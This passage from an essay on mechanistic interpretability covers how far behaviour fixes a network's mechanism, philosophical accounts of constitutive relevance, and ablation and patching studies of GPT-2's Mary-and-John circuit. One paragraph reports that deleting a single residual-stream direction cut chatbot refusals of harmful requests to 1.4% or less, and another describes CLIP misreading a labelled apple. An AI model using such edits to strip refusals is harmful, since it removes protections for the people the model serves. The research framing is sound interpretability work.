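where a stands for one kind of trial, wₐ is the share of trials spent on it, Pₐ is the probability distribution of its results under the actual mechanism, and P′ₐ is the distribution under the rival. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the logarithm of the odds moves towards the actual mechanism after one trial. The experimenter picks the mix of trials that does best against the most similar rival (strictly, inf is the limit that the rivals approach). Ruling out a rival at risk α takes log(1/α) of such evidence, about 3 for a risk of 5%, and each trial supplies at most D*, so dividing the first by the second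 gives the bound.

For claims about circuits, D* is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the threshold. In one of the retrained models, the best pair of heads succeeded 97.5% of the time, so the lower limit for that model is about 70 trials. The procedure from He et al. typically took 391. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads were only half a percentage point above the threshold, so the lower limit is roughly 20,000 trials. The procedure took about 94,000.

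When D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. To show this, He and colleagues built two matched networks. One has four units, each of which computes, with some errors, whether an odd number of the other three are on. The other is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the unit before it, also with errors. The input is the state of the first unit, and the output is the state of one chosen unit two steps later.

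The two networks match because of the way the errors combine. If a unit is right with probability p, call 2p − 1 its fidelity. The units of the first network are right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time, so their fidelities are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70. Over two steps the influence of every starting state except the input cancels out, and the output equals the input with a combined fidelity of

0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155

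In the chain, the signal passes through two links, each with a fidelity of √0.155 ≈ 0.394, so the product is also 0.155. The output therefore matches the input 57.8% of the time in both networks.

The claim was that the first network is integrated, meaning it scores above zero on a measure of how much a system loses when it is cut into parts. The first network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores 0, so the chain is a rival for which the claim is false. Every trial that sets the input and reads the output has the same distribution of results in both networks, so every KL term is zero and D* is zero. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes the two networks, and about 17 such trials give odds of 20 to 1.

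The two networks match only when the experimenter reads the output after exactly two steps. At other delays, behaviour alone separates them. He and colleagues also prove that any such recurrent network has a feed-forward twin for any chosen delay, but a twin made for one delay need not match at the next. Their result applies to a fixed set of behavioural trials, so it doesn't rule out learning more about the networks from their behaviour in other trials.

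### When the difference matters

Suppose two networks assign the same probabilities to outputs for every possible input. Knowing their mechanisms then can't improve predictions of what they will output, because the input-output function already contains those predictions. Some people still have good reasons to care how the networks differ internally. Block wanted to know whether a machine was intelligent. Another reason comes from the debates about machine consciousness that He and colleagues mention, since on many theories consciousness depends on internal organisation.

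The difference in mechanism also matters once somebody damages, retrains or edits the networks. Deleting one entry from a stored table of sums affects only that sum. When Zhong and colleagues cut their two networks down to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers certain distances apart, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. To change the clock face from 59 hours to 60, a programmer would have to rewrite the table's entry for every sum of 59 or more, whereas the clock formula would need only a new spacing between hours.

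He and colleagues edited five chatbot models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. Removing a single direction from each model's residual stream cut refusals to 1.4% or less. Another model might refuse just as often, yet such an edit might reduce its refusals far less. We couldn't predict the edit's effect from the refusal rate alone.

Complete agreement is rare outside toy problems, though. Usually we know only that two networks agree on the inputs somebody has tried. A tester might check 3,000 of the 3,481 sums on the 59-hour face. A table with exactly those 3,000 entries would pass, and so would a network that uses the pizza method with enough circles. The two would differ on the remaining 481 sums, and anyone who knew which system was which could predict this. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps with prediction as well as with the "how" question. For a task this small,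 however, it would be quicker to try some of the remaining sums. There is more reason to look inside when the untried inputs are too many or too unusual to sample well.

### Does safety require knowledge of the mechanism?

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, base an argument about safety on this kind of case. To use a system safely where mistakes have serious consequences, we must be able to anticipate how it will respond to new inputs, and we cannot test them all. Counterfactual explanations, and methods that highlight the important parts of an input, explain particular outputs without showing how the system works as a whole. Engineers who know its functional organisation, meaning what its parts do and how they work together, can apply that knowledge to new situations and see where to intervene. Kästner and Crook conclude that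 such knowledge is a necessary complement to testing.

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say that no one could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests, and that highlighting the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP relies on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the error easy to understand. An airport weapons scanner could have a similar weakness.

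One can reply that a tester who thought of labelling an apple would have found the fault without knowing about any neurons, and could have predicted further errors from the rule that CLIP tends to classify objects by the text on them. Knowing about the neurons is valuable because it suggests better tests, but this doesn't show that safety is impossible without that knowledge. Regulators approve many drugs based on trials before anyone knows how the drugs work. Kästner and Crook could answer that patients tend to resemble the people in the trials, whereas a network may receive inputs unlike any in its tests, including some from people trying to make it fail.

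A more serious reply is that looking inside still requires generalising from a sample. Researchers usually identify a circuit by running interventions on a set of prompts, and the network may rely on other parts for other kinds of prompt. Even He and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about internal evidence, concede that experimenters with access to every weight can try only a finite number of prompts. Studies of mechanism therefore leave some inputs unchecked, as behavioural tests do.

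Kästner and Crook's best evidence against this reply is a study of curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers worked out how a circuit with about 50,000 parameters detects curves, then set the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement responded much as the original did. This understanding should extend to new images, since it describes what the weights do with any image. But the study covers only curve detection in the early layers of one network. Kästner and Crook want explanations of how whole systems work, and they offer no example of one for a system whose safety is in question. Their argument gives a good reason to seek such knowledge when errors would do serious harm and testing is limited, but it doesn't show that safety requires it. They allow that the effort may be worthwhile only in high-stakes uses.

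Some researchers hope to save work by carrying findings over from one model to the next, since systems that perform the same complex task efficiently may converge on similar solutions. The evidence is mixed. McCracken and colleagues found one general plan across many networks that do modular addition, which supports this idea. He and colleagues tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on naming the capitals of countries. All three were at least 99.9% accurate, but the middle-sized model needed two attention heads to carry the answer, while the smaller and larger ones each needed three. An auditor moving between these models could reasonably expect a few heads to carry the answer each time, but would have to search for them again.

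## What makes a part count as a component of a mechanism?

An auditor may find that a model's answer depends on certain attention heads, but that alone doesn't make the heads part of the mechanism. A computer's calculations depend on its power supply too, and the power supply isn't part of the mechanism that performs them. Philosophers of science have argued since 2007 about how to distinguish a mechanism's components from everything else a behaviour depends on, mostly using examples from biology.

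The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, backs up when something touches its head. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and the connections between them, and *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) treats this behaviour as understood from start to finish. Receptors on the head turn the touch into an electrical signal. Sensory neurons, including a pair named ALML and ALMR, pass the signal through other neurons to motor neurons, which make the muscles move the worm backwards.

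Other parts of the worm contribute nothing to backing up. A part's activity is constitutively relevant to a behaviour when it belongs to the mechanism for that behaviour, as ALML's firing belongs to the mechanism for backing up. Constitutive relevance is always relative to a particular behaviour. Craver and colleagues point out that there is no mechanism of the worm as such, only mechanisms for the things it does, so a neuron that helps it back up may have no role in digestion.

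### Mutual manipulability

In his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test for constitutive relevance called mutual manipulability. Let ψ stand for the behaviour of the whole, here the worm's backing up, and φ for the activity of a part, here ALML's firing. The part has to be inside the whole, and two further conditions have to hold:

CR1: when an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁)

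CR2: when an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁)

The functions f and g only express that the result depends on the value the experimenter chose. An intervention is ideal, in Woodward's sense, if it affects the second variable only through the first. Warming the dish would be a poor way to test whether ALML's firing makes the worm back up, because warmth might affect both the neuron and the muscles.

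Biologists run what Craver calls bottom-up experiments, in which they destroy or stimulate a neuron and watch what the worm does. They also run top-down experiments, in which they touch the worm's head and record from the neuron. Şerban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, say Craver's account is popular partly because it seems to fit such practices.

Either kind of experiment can mislead on its own. Stopping a person's heart would stop them from completing a half-written word, but giving them the task doesn't change their heartbeat, so Craver treats the heartbeat as a background condition. Blood flow in the brain does change when a person performs a task, but according to Craver, preventing that change would not stop them from performing it.

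Craver offered his test as a sufficient condition for relevance. A part is a component if both manipulations work and irrelevant if both fail. If only one works, the test does not settle the question. The heartbeat and the blood flow both give mixed results, so the rule as stated excludes neither. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, cite the passage in which Craver excludes blood flow because it fails CR1. They conclude that he must have meant passing the test to be necessary as well as sufficient.

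Craver and colleagues had already rejected this reading in 2021, pointing out that a rule for when both manipulations work and a rule for when both fail do not cover cases where only one works. Their logic is right, but excluding blood flow on Craver's grounds requires a stronger rule than the one he stated.

### The incoherence objection

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, make a more damaging criticism. They argue that nobody could carry out the intervention CR2 requires. The worm's backing up consists of its neurons firing, its muscles contracting and so on, so it can't change unless at least one of these activities changes. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. Anything that changes the behaviour therefore also changes some component, and not through the behaviour, because a whole does not act on its own parts.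 But an ideal intervention on the behaviour could affect the components only through the behaviour, so no such intervention is possible.

The component that changes first doesn't have to be the one under study. Touching the head might directly change only the receptors. But the receptors affect ALML, so the touch still affects ALML by a route that doesn't go through the worm's behaviour as a whole.

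Baumgartner and Gebharter consider three ways to draw the causal arrows, where I is the intervention:

(A) I → ψ → φ

(B) I → φ → ψ

(C) φ ← I → ψ

In A and B, a whole and its part are cause and effect. Most philosophers in this debate reject that for a reason David Lewis gave, which is that a cause has to be distinct from its effect. For example, speaking a whole sentence does not cause speaking its first half. C follows this rule, but its intervention is not ideal because it changes both variables directly.

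No part ever passes the test. If a part must pass to be a component, then no mechanism has any components, and if passing is merely sufficient, the test is useless for identifying them.

Other critics drew different conclusions from the same conflict. Leuridan (2012) argued that if we can change the part by intervening on the whole, and the whole by intervening on the part, then on Woodward's theory each causes the other. Constitutive relevance would then be a special form of causation that runs in both directions. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, still held that wholes and parts don't cause each other, but denied that the interventions are ideal. He interpreted the experiments as "fat-handed" interventions, which change more than their target, as in C.

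Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an ideal intervention may also change whatever its target non-causally depends on. Touching the worm could then be an ideal intervention on its behaviour. But Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the relaxed theory makes the whole a cause of its parts, which most mechanists wanted to avoid.

### Dividing the behaviour in time

In the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Gualtiero Piccinini replied that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, so something must be wrong with the objection. This reply is too quick, because the critics accept that biologists touch worms and record from neurons, but deny that touching a worm's head is an ideal intervention on its backing up as a whole. Piccinini also suggested, more usefully, that a top-down experiment acts on the *input* to the behaviour, and the input then affects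 the part.

Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, worked out a reply along these lines. Her example is a mouse that swims in a pool of cloudy liquid until it finds a hidden platform. The swim as a whole can't cause the activity of the mouse's hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, because the swim includes that activity. But starting the mouse at a different place in the pool may change what its hippocampus does a little later, and changing that hippocampal activity may change when the mouse finds the platform. These events don't overlap, so they can be causes and effects in the ordinary way.

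Krickel therefore counts a part's activity as constitutively relevant if it occurs in the whole during the behaviour, is caused by an earlier stage of the behaviour, and causes a later one. The activity of the mouse's stomach would normally meet neither causal condition. The hippocampus's activity is causally related only to stages of the swim, so its relation to the whole swim remains non-causal.

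Her definition applies to one animal on one occasion. A mouse with a weak stomach might growl whenever it swam fast, and the growling might disturb its movements. The stomach would then be relevant to that mouse's swimming, though not to swimming in mice generally. Researchers have to compare many animals before they can make the general claim.

### Three experiments that have to match

Craver and colleagues also divide the behaviour in time. They describe it as a process that runs from starting conditions, ψin, to end conditions, ψout. For the worm, ψin is the touch on the head and ψout is the backward movement. A biologist who performs a top-down experiment changes ψin, which gives a fourth way to draw the arrows:

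(D) I → ψin → … → φ → … → ψout

No arrow runs between the whole process and one of its parts, so the incoherence disappears. They call their revised test matched interlevel experiments. For ALML, it requires three results:

- **Inhibit:** when a biologist touches the head but prevents ALML from firing, the worm doesn't back up, or backs up differently.
- **Stimulate:** when a biologist makes ALML fire by passing current into it, the worm backs up.
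- **Record:** when a biologist touches the head and the worm backs up, ALML fires.

The activity that the biologist inhibits or stimulates must also be of the same kind as the activity she records, and the two must have overlapping ranges of values.

To see why this is necessary, suppose that touching the head makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts. The biologist then stimulates the neuron with steady pulses, 80 a second, and the worm turns. She could call the neuron "activated" in both experiments, but she has shown only that touch causes bursts and that steady firing causes turning, not that the bursts cause turning.

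The amount of activity can differ as well as the kind. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, but it can't kill the neuron the way extreme overstimulation can. Craver and colleagues admit they can't yet say in general what makes two activities the same kind, or how much their ranges have to overlap.

Craver and colleagues also stress that a part can fail the test and still count as a component, and they give two examples. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma on its own, so removing one may have no visible effect. Removing a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, does make pedalling useless, but nobody can propel a bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling doesn't change it.

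### What lies between start and end

Craver and colleagues claim that constitutive relevance, the relation that makes a part a component, consists in lying causally between ψin and ψout. On their account, the test works because it provides evidence of this relation, which could hold even if nobody ran any experiments.

The idea of causal betweenness is older than this debate. Hans Reichenbach defined it in 1956 in terms of probabilities. Roughly, B lies between A and C if

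P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B)

On one account, an event B lies between A and C only if C is more likely given B than given A, and learning about A tells us nothing more about C once we know that B happened. Salmon objected that when a ball goes into the goal off the referee's head, the bounce lies between the kick and the goal even if it made a goal less likely. Craver and colleagues follow him in requiring a process in which each stage helps to produce the next, but they leave open what counts as producing.

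Baumgartner and Casini argue in their 2025 paper that "causally between" could mean three things, none of which fits the rest of the account. It might mean only that the part is on a causal path from start to end. In that case, the recording experiment and either of the others would be enough, and the matching condition would be unnecessary. Brushing affects ALML's firing rate, which can affect whether the neuron survives. There is therefore a path from brushing to cell death, even though brushing never kills the neuron.

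If it means that influence actually passes from start to end through the part, the matching condition has a purpose, but the test is no longer sufficient. Baumgartner and Casini show this with an abstract example in which the background conditions vary. In terms of the worm, suppose that a second route leads from the head to the muscles, and that ALML works differently at three temperatures:

| Dish | Effect of touch on ALML | Effect of ALML on backing up | Result obtained |
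|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | None, since ALML fires anyway | Needed, together with the second route | Inhibit |
| Mild | None | Enough by itself | Stimulate |
| Warm | Makes ALML fire | None, since the second route is enough | Record |

A biologist who ran each experiment in a different dish could get all three positive results, with matching activity, even though touching the head doesn't influence the worm's movement through ALML in any of the dishes.

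The example is artificial, but experimenters could avoid the same mistake in practice by running all three experiments in the same dish, because no dish gives all three results. Baumgartner and Casini recommend checking more directly, by keeping the background stable, blocking the second route, and seeing whether touching the head still makes a difference. Craver's 2007 conditions referred to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", and the 2021 version would be better with a similar restriction.

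The remaining possibility is that "between" also covers standing conditions that affect how the process runs, such as the bottom bracket. But bicycles also need gravity and moderate temperatures, which nobody would call components. Restricting the standing conditions to parts of the bicycle would bring back the acting whole, which Craver and colleagues removed from their account to escape the earlier problem. Baumgartner and Casini are persuasive here. Pedalling turns the spindle but has no effect on the bracket, so it is hard to see how the bracket could be *causally* between pedalling and moving.

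### Accounts without ideal interventions

Jens Harbecke (2010) and Mark Couch (2011) define components without mentioning ideal interventions. Their regularity accounts are based on J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. On these accounts, a component is an insufficient but necessary part of a collection that is sufficient for the behaviour. ALML's firing isn't enough by itself for the worm to back up, but it belongs to a collection of activities that is enough and wouldn't be without it.

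This works for the kidneys. Each kidney is a necessary part of a different sufficient collection, even though a person can live with only one. Craver and colleagues find the idea appealing for such cases, but they think it still needs to be connected to their own account, which concerns particular events rather than general types.

Baumgartner and Casini (2017), in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, turn the incoherence objection into a definition. If nobody can change the worm's behaviour without changing at least one of its components, researchers can use that fact to identify the components. On Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling account, the components are a set of activities that are parts of the behaviour and meet three further conditions. Every known cause of the behaviour must also affect at least one member of the set. Removing any member must leave a set that fails this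 condition. And the coupling between the behaviour and the set must persist however many further causes researchers take into account.

A set containing only the firing of ALML and ALMR would fail if stimulating the motor neurons made the worm back up without affecting those two. For some other set, researchers may keep looking for a cause that changes the behaviour without affecting any of the set's members and never find one. They may then infer that the members constitute the behaviour, because this best explains why no such cause can be found. The account is abductive because it relies on inference to the best explanation.

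Krickel raised several objections to accounts of this type. In one, a huge hammer smashes into a moving car, stopping it and breaking its windscreen. The windscreen isn't a component of the car's driving, but she argued that Baumgartner and Gebharter's version could not exclude it. The ban on dispensable members seems to answer this objection, because one could leave the windscreen out of the set of components and the hammer would still affect other parts whose activity makes the car move.

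Krickel's other objections are harder to answer. No finite series of experiments can show that *every* cause of a behaviour also affects one of its components, and she doubts that scientists reason this way. She also objects that these accounts treat a behaviour as a single variable. A nerve impulse rises, peaks and falls, and different components are responsible for each phase, so researchers want to know which component explains which phase. Baumgartner and Casini accept that the inference is inductive, but they still think their account is better than the 2021 one for determining which parts are *not* components.

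### What experimenters may conclude

Some of these disagreements could remain even if we knew everything about the worm. Leuridan and Craver could agree on the result of every possible experiment on ALML and still disagree about whether constitution is a form of causation. Baumgartner and Casini object that the 2021 account makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, because touch, firing and movement form an ordinary causal chain. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks mechanisms involve a non-causal kind of dependence, but it gives a biologist no reason to record from a different neuron. The dispute about intervening on wholes is similar, since the revised description did not change the experiments.

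The bottom bracket is a less clear case. Everyone agrees that the bicycle won't work without it, and that pedalling doesn't change it. They disagree only about whether to call it a component. This affects what they list in an explanation but not what they predict.

What experimenters may infer depends on what a failed test shows. Philosophers and cognitive scientists who debate whether thinking can extend beyond the body have begun to use the matched tests. One of them uses the tests to argue that a wearable holographic device is part of the process by which its user predicts protein structure. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the test can't settle such a debate fairly, because passing it is evidence for including the device but failing it isn't evidence either way.

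An experimenter needs more than a single negative result to exclude a part from a mechanism, because a backup may compensate when the part is disabled. She could look for a backup, for instance by disabling both kidneys instead of one, and check that the part still makes no difference under the conditions that interest her. Similarly, a researcher who switches off an attention head and sees no change in the output needs further evidence to exclude that head.

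## Do ablation and patching show which parts of a network matter?

These tests are easier to run on a neural network than on a worm. A researcher can switch off one attention head for a single sentence, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and rerun the sentence as often as needed. Each of the three experiments that Craver and colleagues require has a counterpart in neural networks. The starting condition is a prompt that sets the task, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and the end condition is the model's scores for the next word.

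To inhibit a part, a researcher runs the task prompt and either ablates the part or patches in its activation from a prompt without the task. To stimulate it, she runs a prompt without the task and patches in the part's activation from the task prompt. She can also stimulate it by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations. To record from it, she runs the task prompt and reads the part's activations, without intervening in the network. The matching condition requires the inserted activations to be of the same kind and size as those she records while the model does the task. Patching has an advantage over steering here because a patched activation comes from a real run of the model.

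A researcher needs a list of parts before she can test any of them. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) accepts neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation as possible components of a network's mechanism, but notes that it is seldom clear what a single neuron contributes to what the network does. Wang and colleagues (2022) chose attention heads when they studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers still use the circuit they found to check new methods.

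### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the answer in three steps. It identifies the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assigned these steps to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
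| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repeat by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
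| Backup name mover | 8 | Affect the answer mainly after the name movers are gone |

They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes through the network. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names. In the first round, they patched each head's direct route to the logits, which passes through no other head. Patching the three name movers caused the largest drops in the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". They then looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and continued in this way towards the start of the circuit.

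Recorded activations then suggested what each group does. The name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.59, and the more a head attended to a name, the more it tended to raise that name's logit. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

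Their most informative experiment concerned the S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John). These heads might make the name movers avoid the word "John", or avoid the place where "John" first appears. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from altered sentences that reversed one of these signals or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" by 3.16, almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary" before.

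### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Finding heads one at a time doesn't show that the list is right as a whole, so Wang and colleagues proposed three checks on a circuit C in a model M. Let F(C) be the average logit difference after they ablate every head outside C, using averages from the three-name sentences. The circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For their circuit the gap was 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's lead of 3.56.

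A faithful circuit can still leave out parts the model uses. If a model contains two copies of the same machinery and either one is enough, a circuit with only one copy will be perfectly faithful. For a circuit to be complete, it has to go on resembling the model as both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small, where ∖ means "without". Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole groups gave small differences, but a search for bad cases found some as large as 3.09, which is 87% of the original lead. The circuit therefore failed its hardest test, as they say themselves.

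Minimality guards against heads that don't belong. For each head v there should be some set K such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

Every head in the circuit passed, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original lead.

Faithfulness is the weakest of the three checks, as a comparison in the same paper shows. A circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, so it would be preferred on faithfulness alone. But it was easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because removing the same group of heads from both reduced its performance much more than the full model's.

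Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs running throughout. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task. The MLPs are missing from the circuit because nobody tested whether they belonged in it, so their absence does not show that they play no part.

A model that followed the three-step algorithm and discarded every repeated name would have no name left in sentences that mention both John and Mary twice. Wang and colleagues tried such sentences, and GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of them, far more than usual. It still gave "Mary" the higher probability in the rest, so the algorithm can't fully explain how the model chooses between the names.

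### Redundancy and interaction

Suppose a network outputs 1 when a + b is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, where a and b are the activations of two parts. When both are 1, setting either to 0 changes nothing, so ablation suggests neither part matters. When both are 0, setting either to 1 changes the output, so patching suggests each part is enough by itself. If the rule instead requires a + b to be at least 2, the same ablation changes the output and the same patch does nothing.

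Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how often real heads behave in these two ways. Write Y(part, rest) for the output, where "on" means activations from the task prompt and "off" means activations from a prompt without the task. Ablation measures Y(on, on) − Y(off, on). Inserting the part measures Y(on, off) − Y(off, off). The first minus the second is the interaction:

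Y(on, on) − Y(off, on) − Y(on, off) + Y(off, off)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the rule that needs only one part, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the rule that needs both. It is zero when the part's effect simply adds to the effect of everything else. The two kinds of patching agree only when the interaction is negligible, though many researchers had treated them as roughly equivalent.

In GPT-2 small, ablating a head and inserting its activation often give different pictures of how much it matters. Ablating L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the three name movers, by replacing its activation with one from a three-name sentence lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. Inserting its task activation into a three-name sentence raised the difference by 2.58. L9H9 ranks first among all the heads by insertion but twelfth by ablation. The nine previous token, duplicate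 token and induction heads all rank in the top 26 by ablation, but only one of them does by insertion, at nineteenth, because their signals have almost no effect unless other heads are active too.

These results make it hard to apply the matched experiments head by head. Most of the nine early heads would fail the stimulation test, and some of the late heads would show little effect in the inhibition test. These failures don't rule the heads out as components, since a component can fail the matched tests, but they show that exceptions like the kidneys and the bottom bracket are common in at least this network.

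Groups of heads also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference in favor of "Mary" by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. No single number can measure how much those heads matter, because even the direction of their effect depends on which other heads are active.

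### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail at the task. Path patching then showed that other heads had begun to affect the output directly. The researchers kept the eight with the strongest effect and called them backup name movers. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so might lead a model to develop backups.

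Researchers have since found similar compensation in larger models and call it self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the history. McGrath and colleagues found that layers of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, compensated for one another, and named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair most systematically and concluded that it is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

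Ahmad and colleagues think some later parts of the intact model already counteract the signal from an earlier part, and do so less when an ablation weakens that signal. On this account, nothing switches on after the ablation. A researcher who compares only the intact model with the ablated one can't distinguish this from a spare part starting up, because two points fit both a straight line and a sudden jump.

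They therefore changed the earlier signal by degrees. Take a pair of sentences that differ only in the swapped names, and let a part's activation be a on the first and a′ on the second. If m is the midpoint and v is the value the researcher sets, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is 1 when the part keeps its own activation, −1 when it has the activation from the other sentence, and 0 halfway between. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, over 300 sentence pairs, and measured how much ten heads in the next two layers contributed to the right answer. For seven of the ten, the contribution changed linearly between doses of 1 and −1, rising as the name movers' signal fell. One negative name mover, L10H7, had a slope of −0.89, seven times steeper than any other head's.

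The straight lines are modest evidence against the idea that some components are spares that act only when another fails. The researchers fitted each line to three doses and tested it on two others in between, which shows that the response is smooth but doesn't rule out a gentle curve. Seven of the ten heads passed, but all ten did under a different convention for the reference values. The researchers also tested four larger chat models on judging statements true or false. There, 68 of the 81 components they examined followed a line, but they had picked those components because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth.

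The two 2026 papers used different methods but broadly agree on which backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H2 contributes 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.31 once the name movers are gone, while L11H2 changes from −0.36 to +0.24. In the dose experiment, these two heads also had the steepest responses of the backup heads on Wang and colleagues' list. L10H1 and L10H10 hardly react in either study. They look like ordinary, weaker name movers, so "backup" is a poor name for them.

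On either account, a small effect from ablating a name mover doesn't show that the head is unimportant, because the measured effect is that of losing the head minus whatever the other heads make up. To find out how much they make up, an experimenter has to ablate the heads together or hold the others fixed.

### Levels and contrasts

Ablation and patching can give different results even in a network with no redundancy or repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model in which each part adds its own term to a running sum. Suppose a part's term is 5 on one input and 1 on another. Patching the term from the first input into the second changes the sum by 4, the difference between the two terms. Deleting the part on the second input changes the sum by 1, its full term on that input. The size of one effect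 does not limit the size of the other.

Suppose two such parts each add a term to a constant of −4, and the network answers "yes" if the total is positive. Each term is 5 on the first input and 1 on the second, so the totals are 5 + 5 − 4 = 6 and 1 + 1 − 4 = −2. Patching either part from the first input into the second gives 5 + 1 − 4 = 2, which reverses the answer. Ablating either part, by setting its term to zero, changes neither answer, since the totals become 1 and −3. Someone who only patched would therefore call each part decisive, while someone who only ablated would call each dispensable. Khemais points out that people take this pattern for self-repair, but here neither part has reacted to the other's ablation.

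A part whose term is 10 on every input shows the reverse. Patching it between inputs changes nothing, because its term is the same on both, but deleting it may ruin every answer. Such a part is like a computer's power supply. Patching between two well-chosen prompts ignores parts like this, while ablation with zeros does not. That is a better reason than convenience to prefer patching if the researcher wants to know how the network tells the two prompts apart. But patching will miss some of what the network needs in order to answer at all.

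### Activations that the task never produces

The dose formula also shows what can go wrong with matching. Suppose a head's activation is 6 on the sentence under study and 2 on its partner. The midpoint is 4, so setting the head to zero gives a dose of 2(4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2, well past the partner's dose of −1. The researcher meant to remove the head's signal but instead inserted an exaggerated version of the opposite signal.

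Ablation with averages is safer, but it can still push a part too far. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the activations it would give the two name movers. These fell outside the range between a sentence pair's own two activations for 8% of pairs in L9H9 and 40% in L9H6. Outside that range, most of the later heads stopped following their straight lines. An experiment that pushes a part this far shows how the network reacts to an unusual state, which may differ from how it does the task. Similarly, overstimulating the worm's neuron until it dies reveals little about touch.

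Patching only one direction within an activation can mislead researchers in a subtler way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this in 2023 as an interpretability illusion, and reported cases in the Mary and John task and in the recall of facts. In a small invented example of the illusion, unit A is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later part of the network uses it. Unit B is 0 on every ordinary sentence, though changing it would affect later parts. Unit C carries the answer to the output, also as 1 or −1. The final score is C + 2B, and a positive score means "Mary".

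On a "John" sentence, patching A from a "Mary" sentence does nothing because no later part of the network uses it. Patching B does nothing because it replaces 0 with 0. But if a researcher patches the sum A + B and leaves the difference A − B alone, the sum changes from −1 to 1 and the difference stays at −1, which makes A equal to 0 and B equal to 1. The score becomes −1 + 2 = 1, and the model answers "Mary". The patch changes the answer by using information from A, which has no effect on the output, to activate B, which the network never uses for this task. This can make the experiment seem to have found where the network stores the name.

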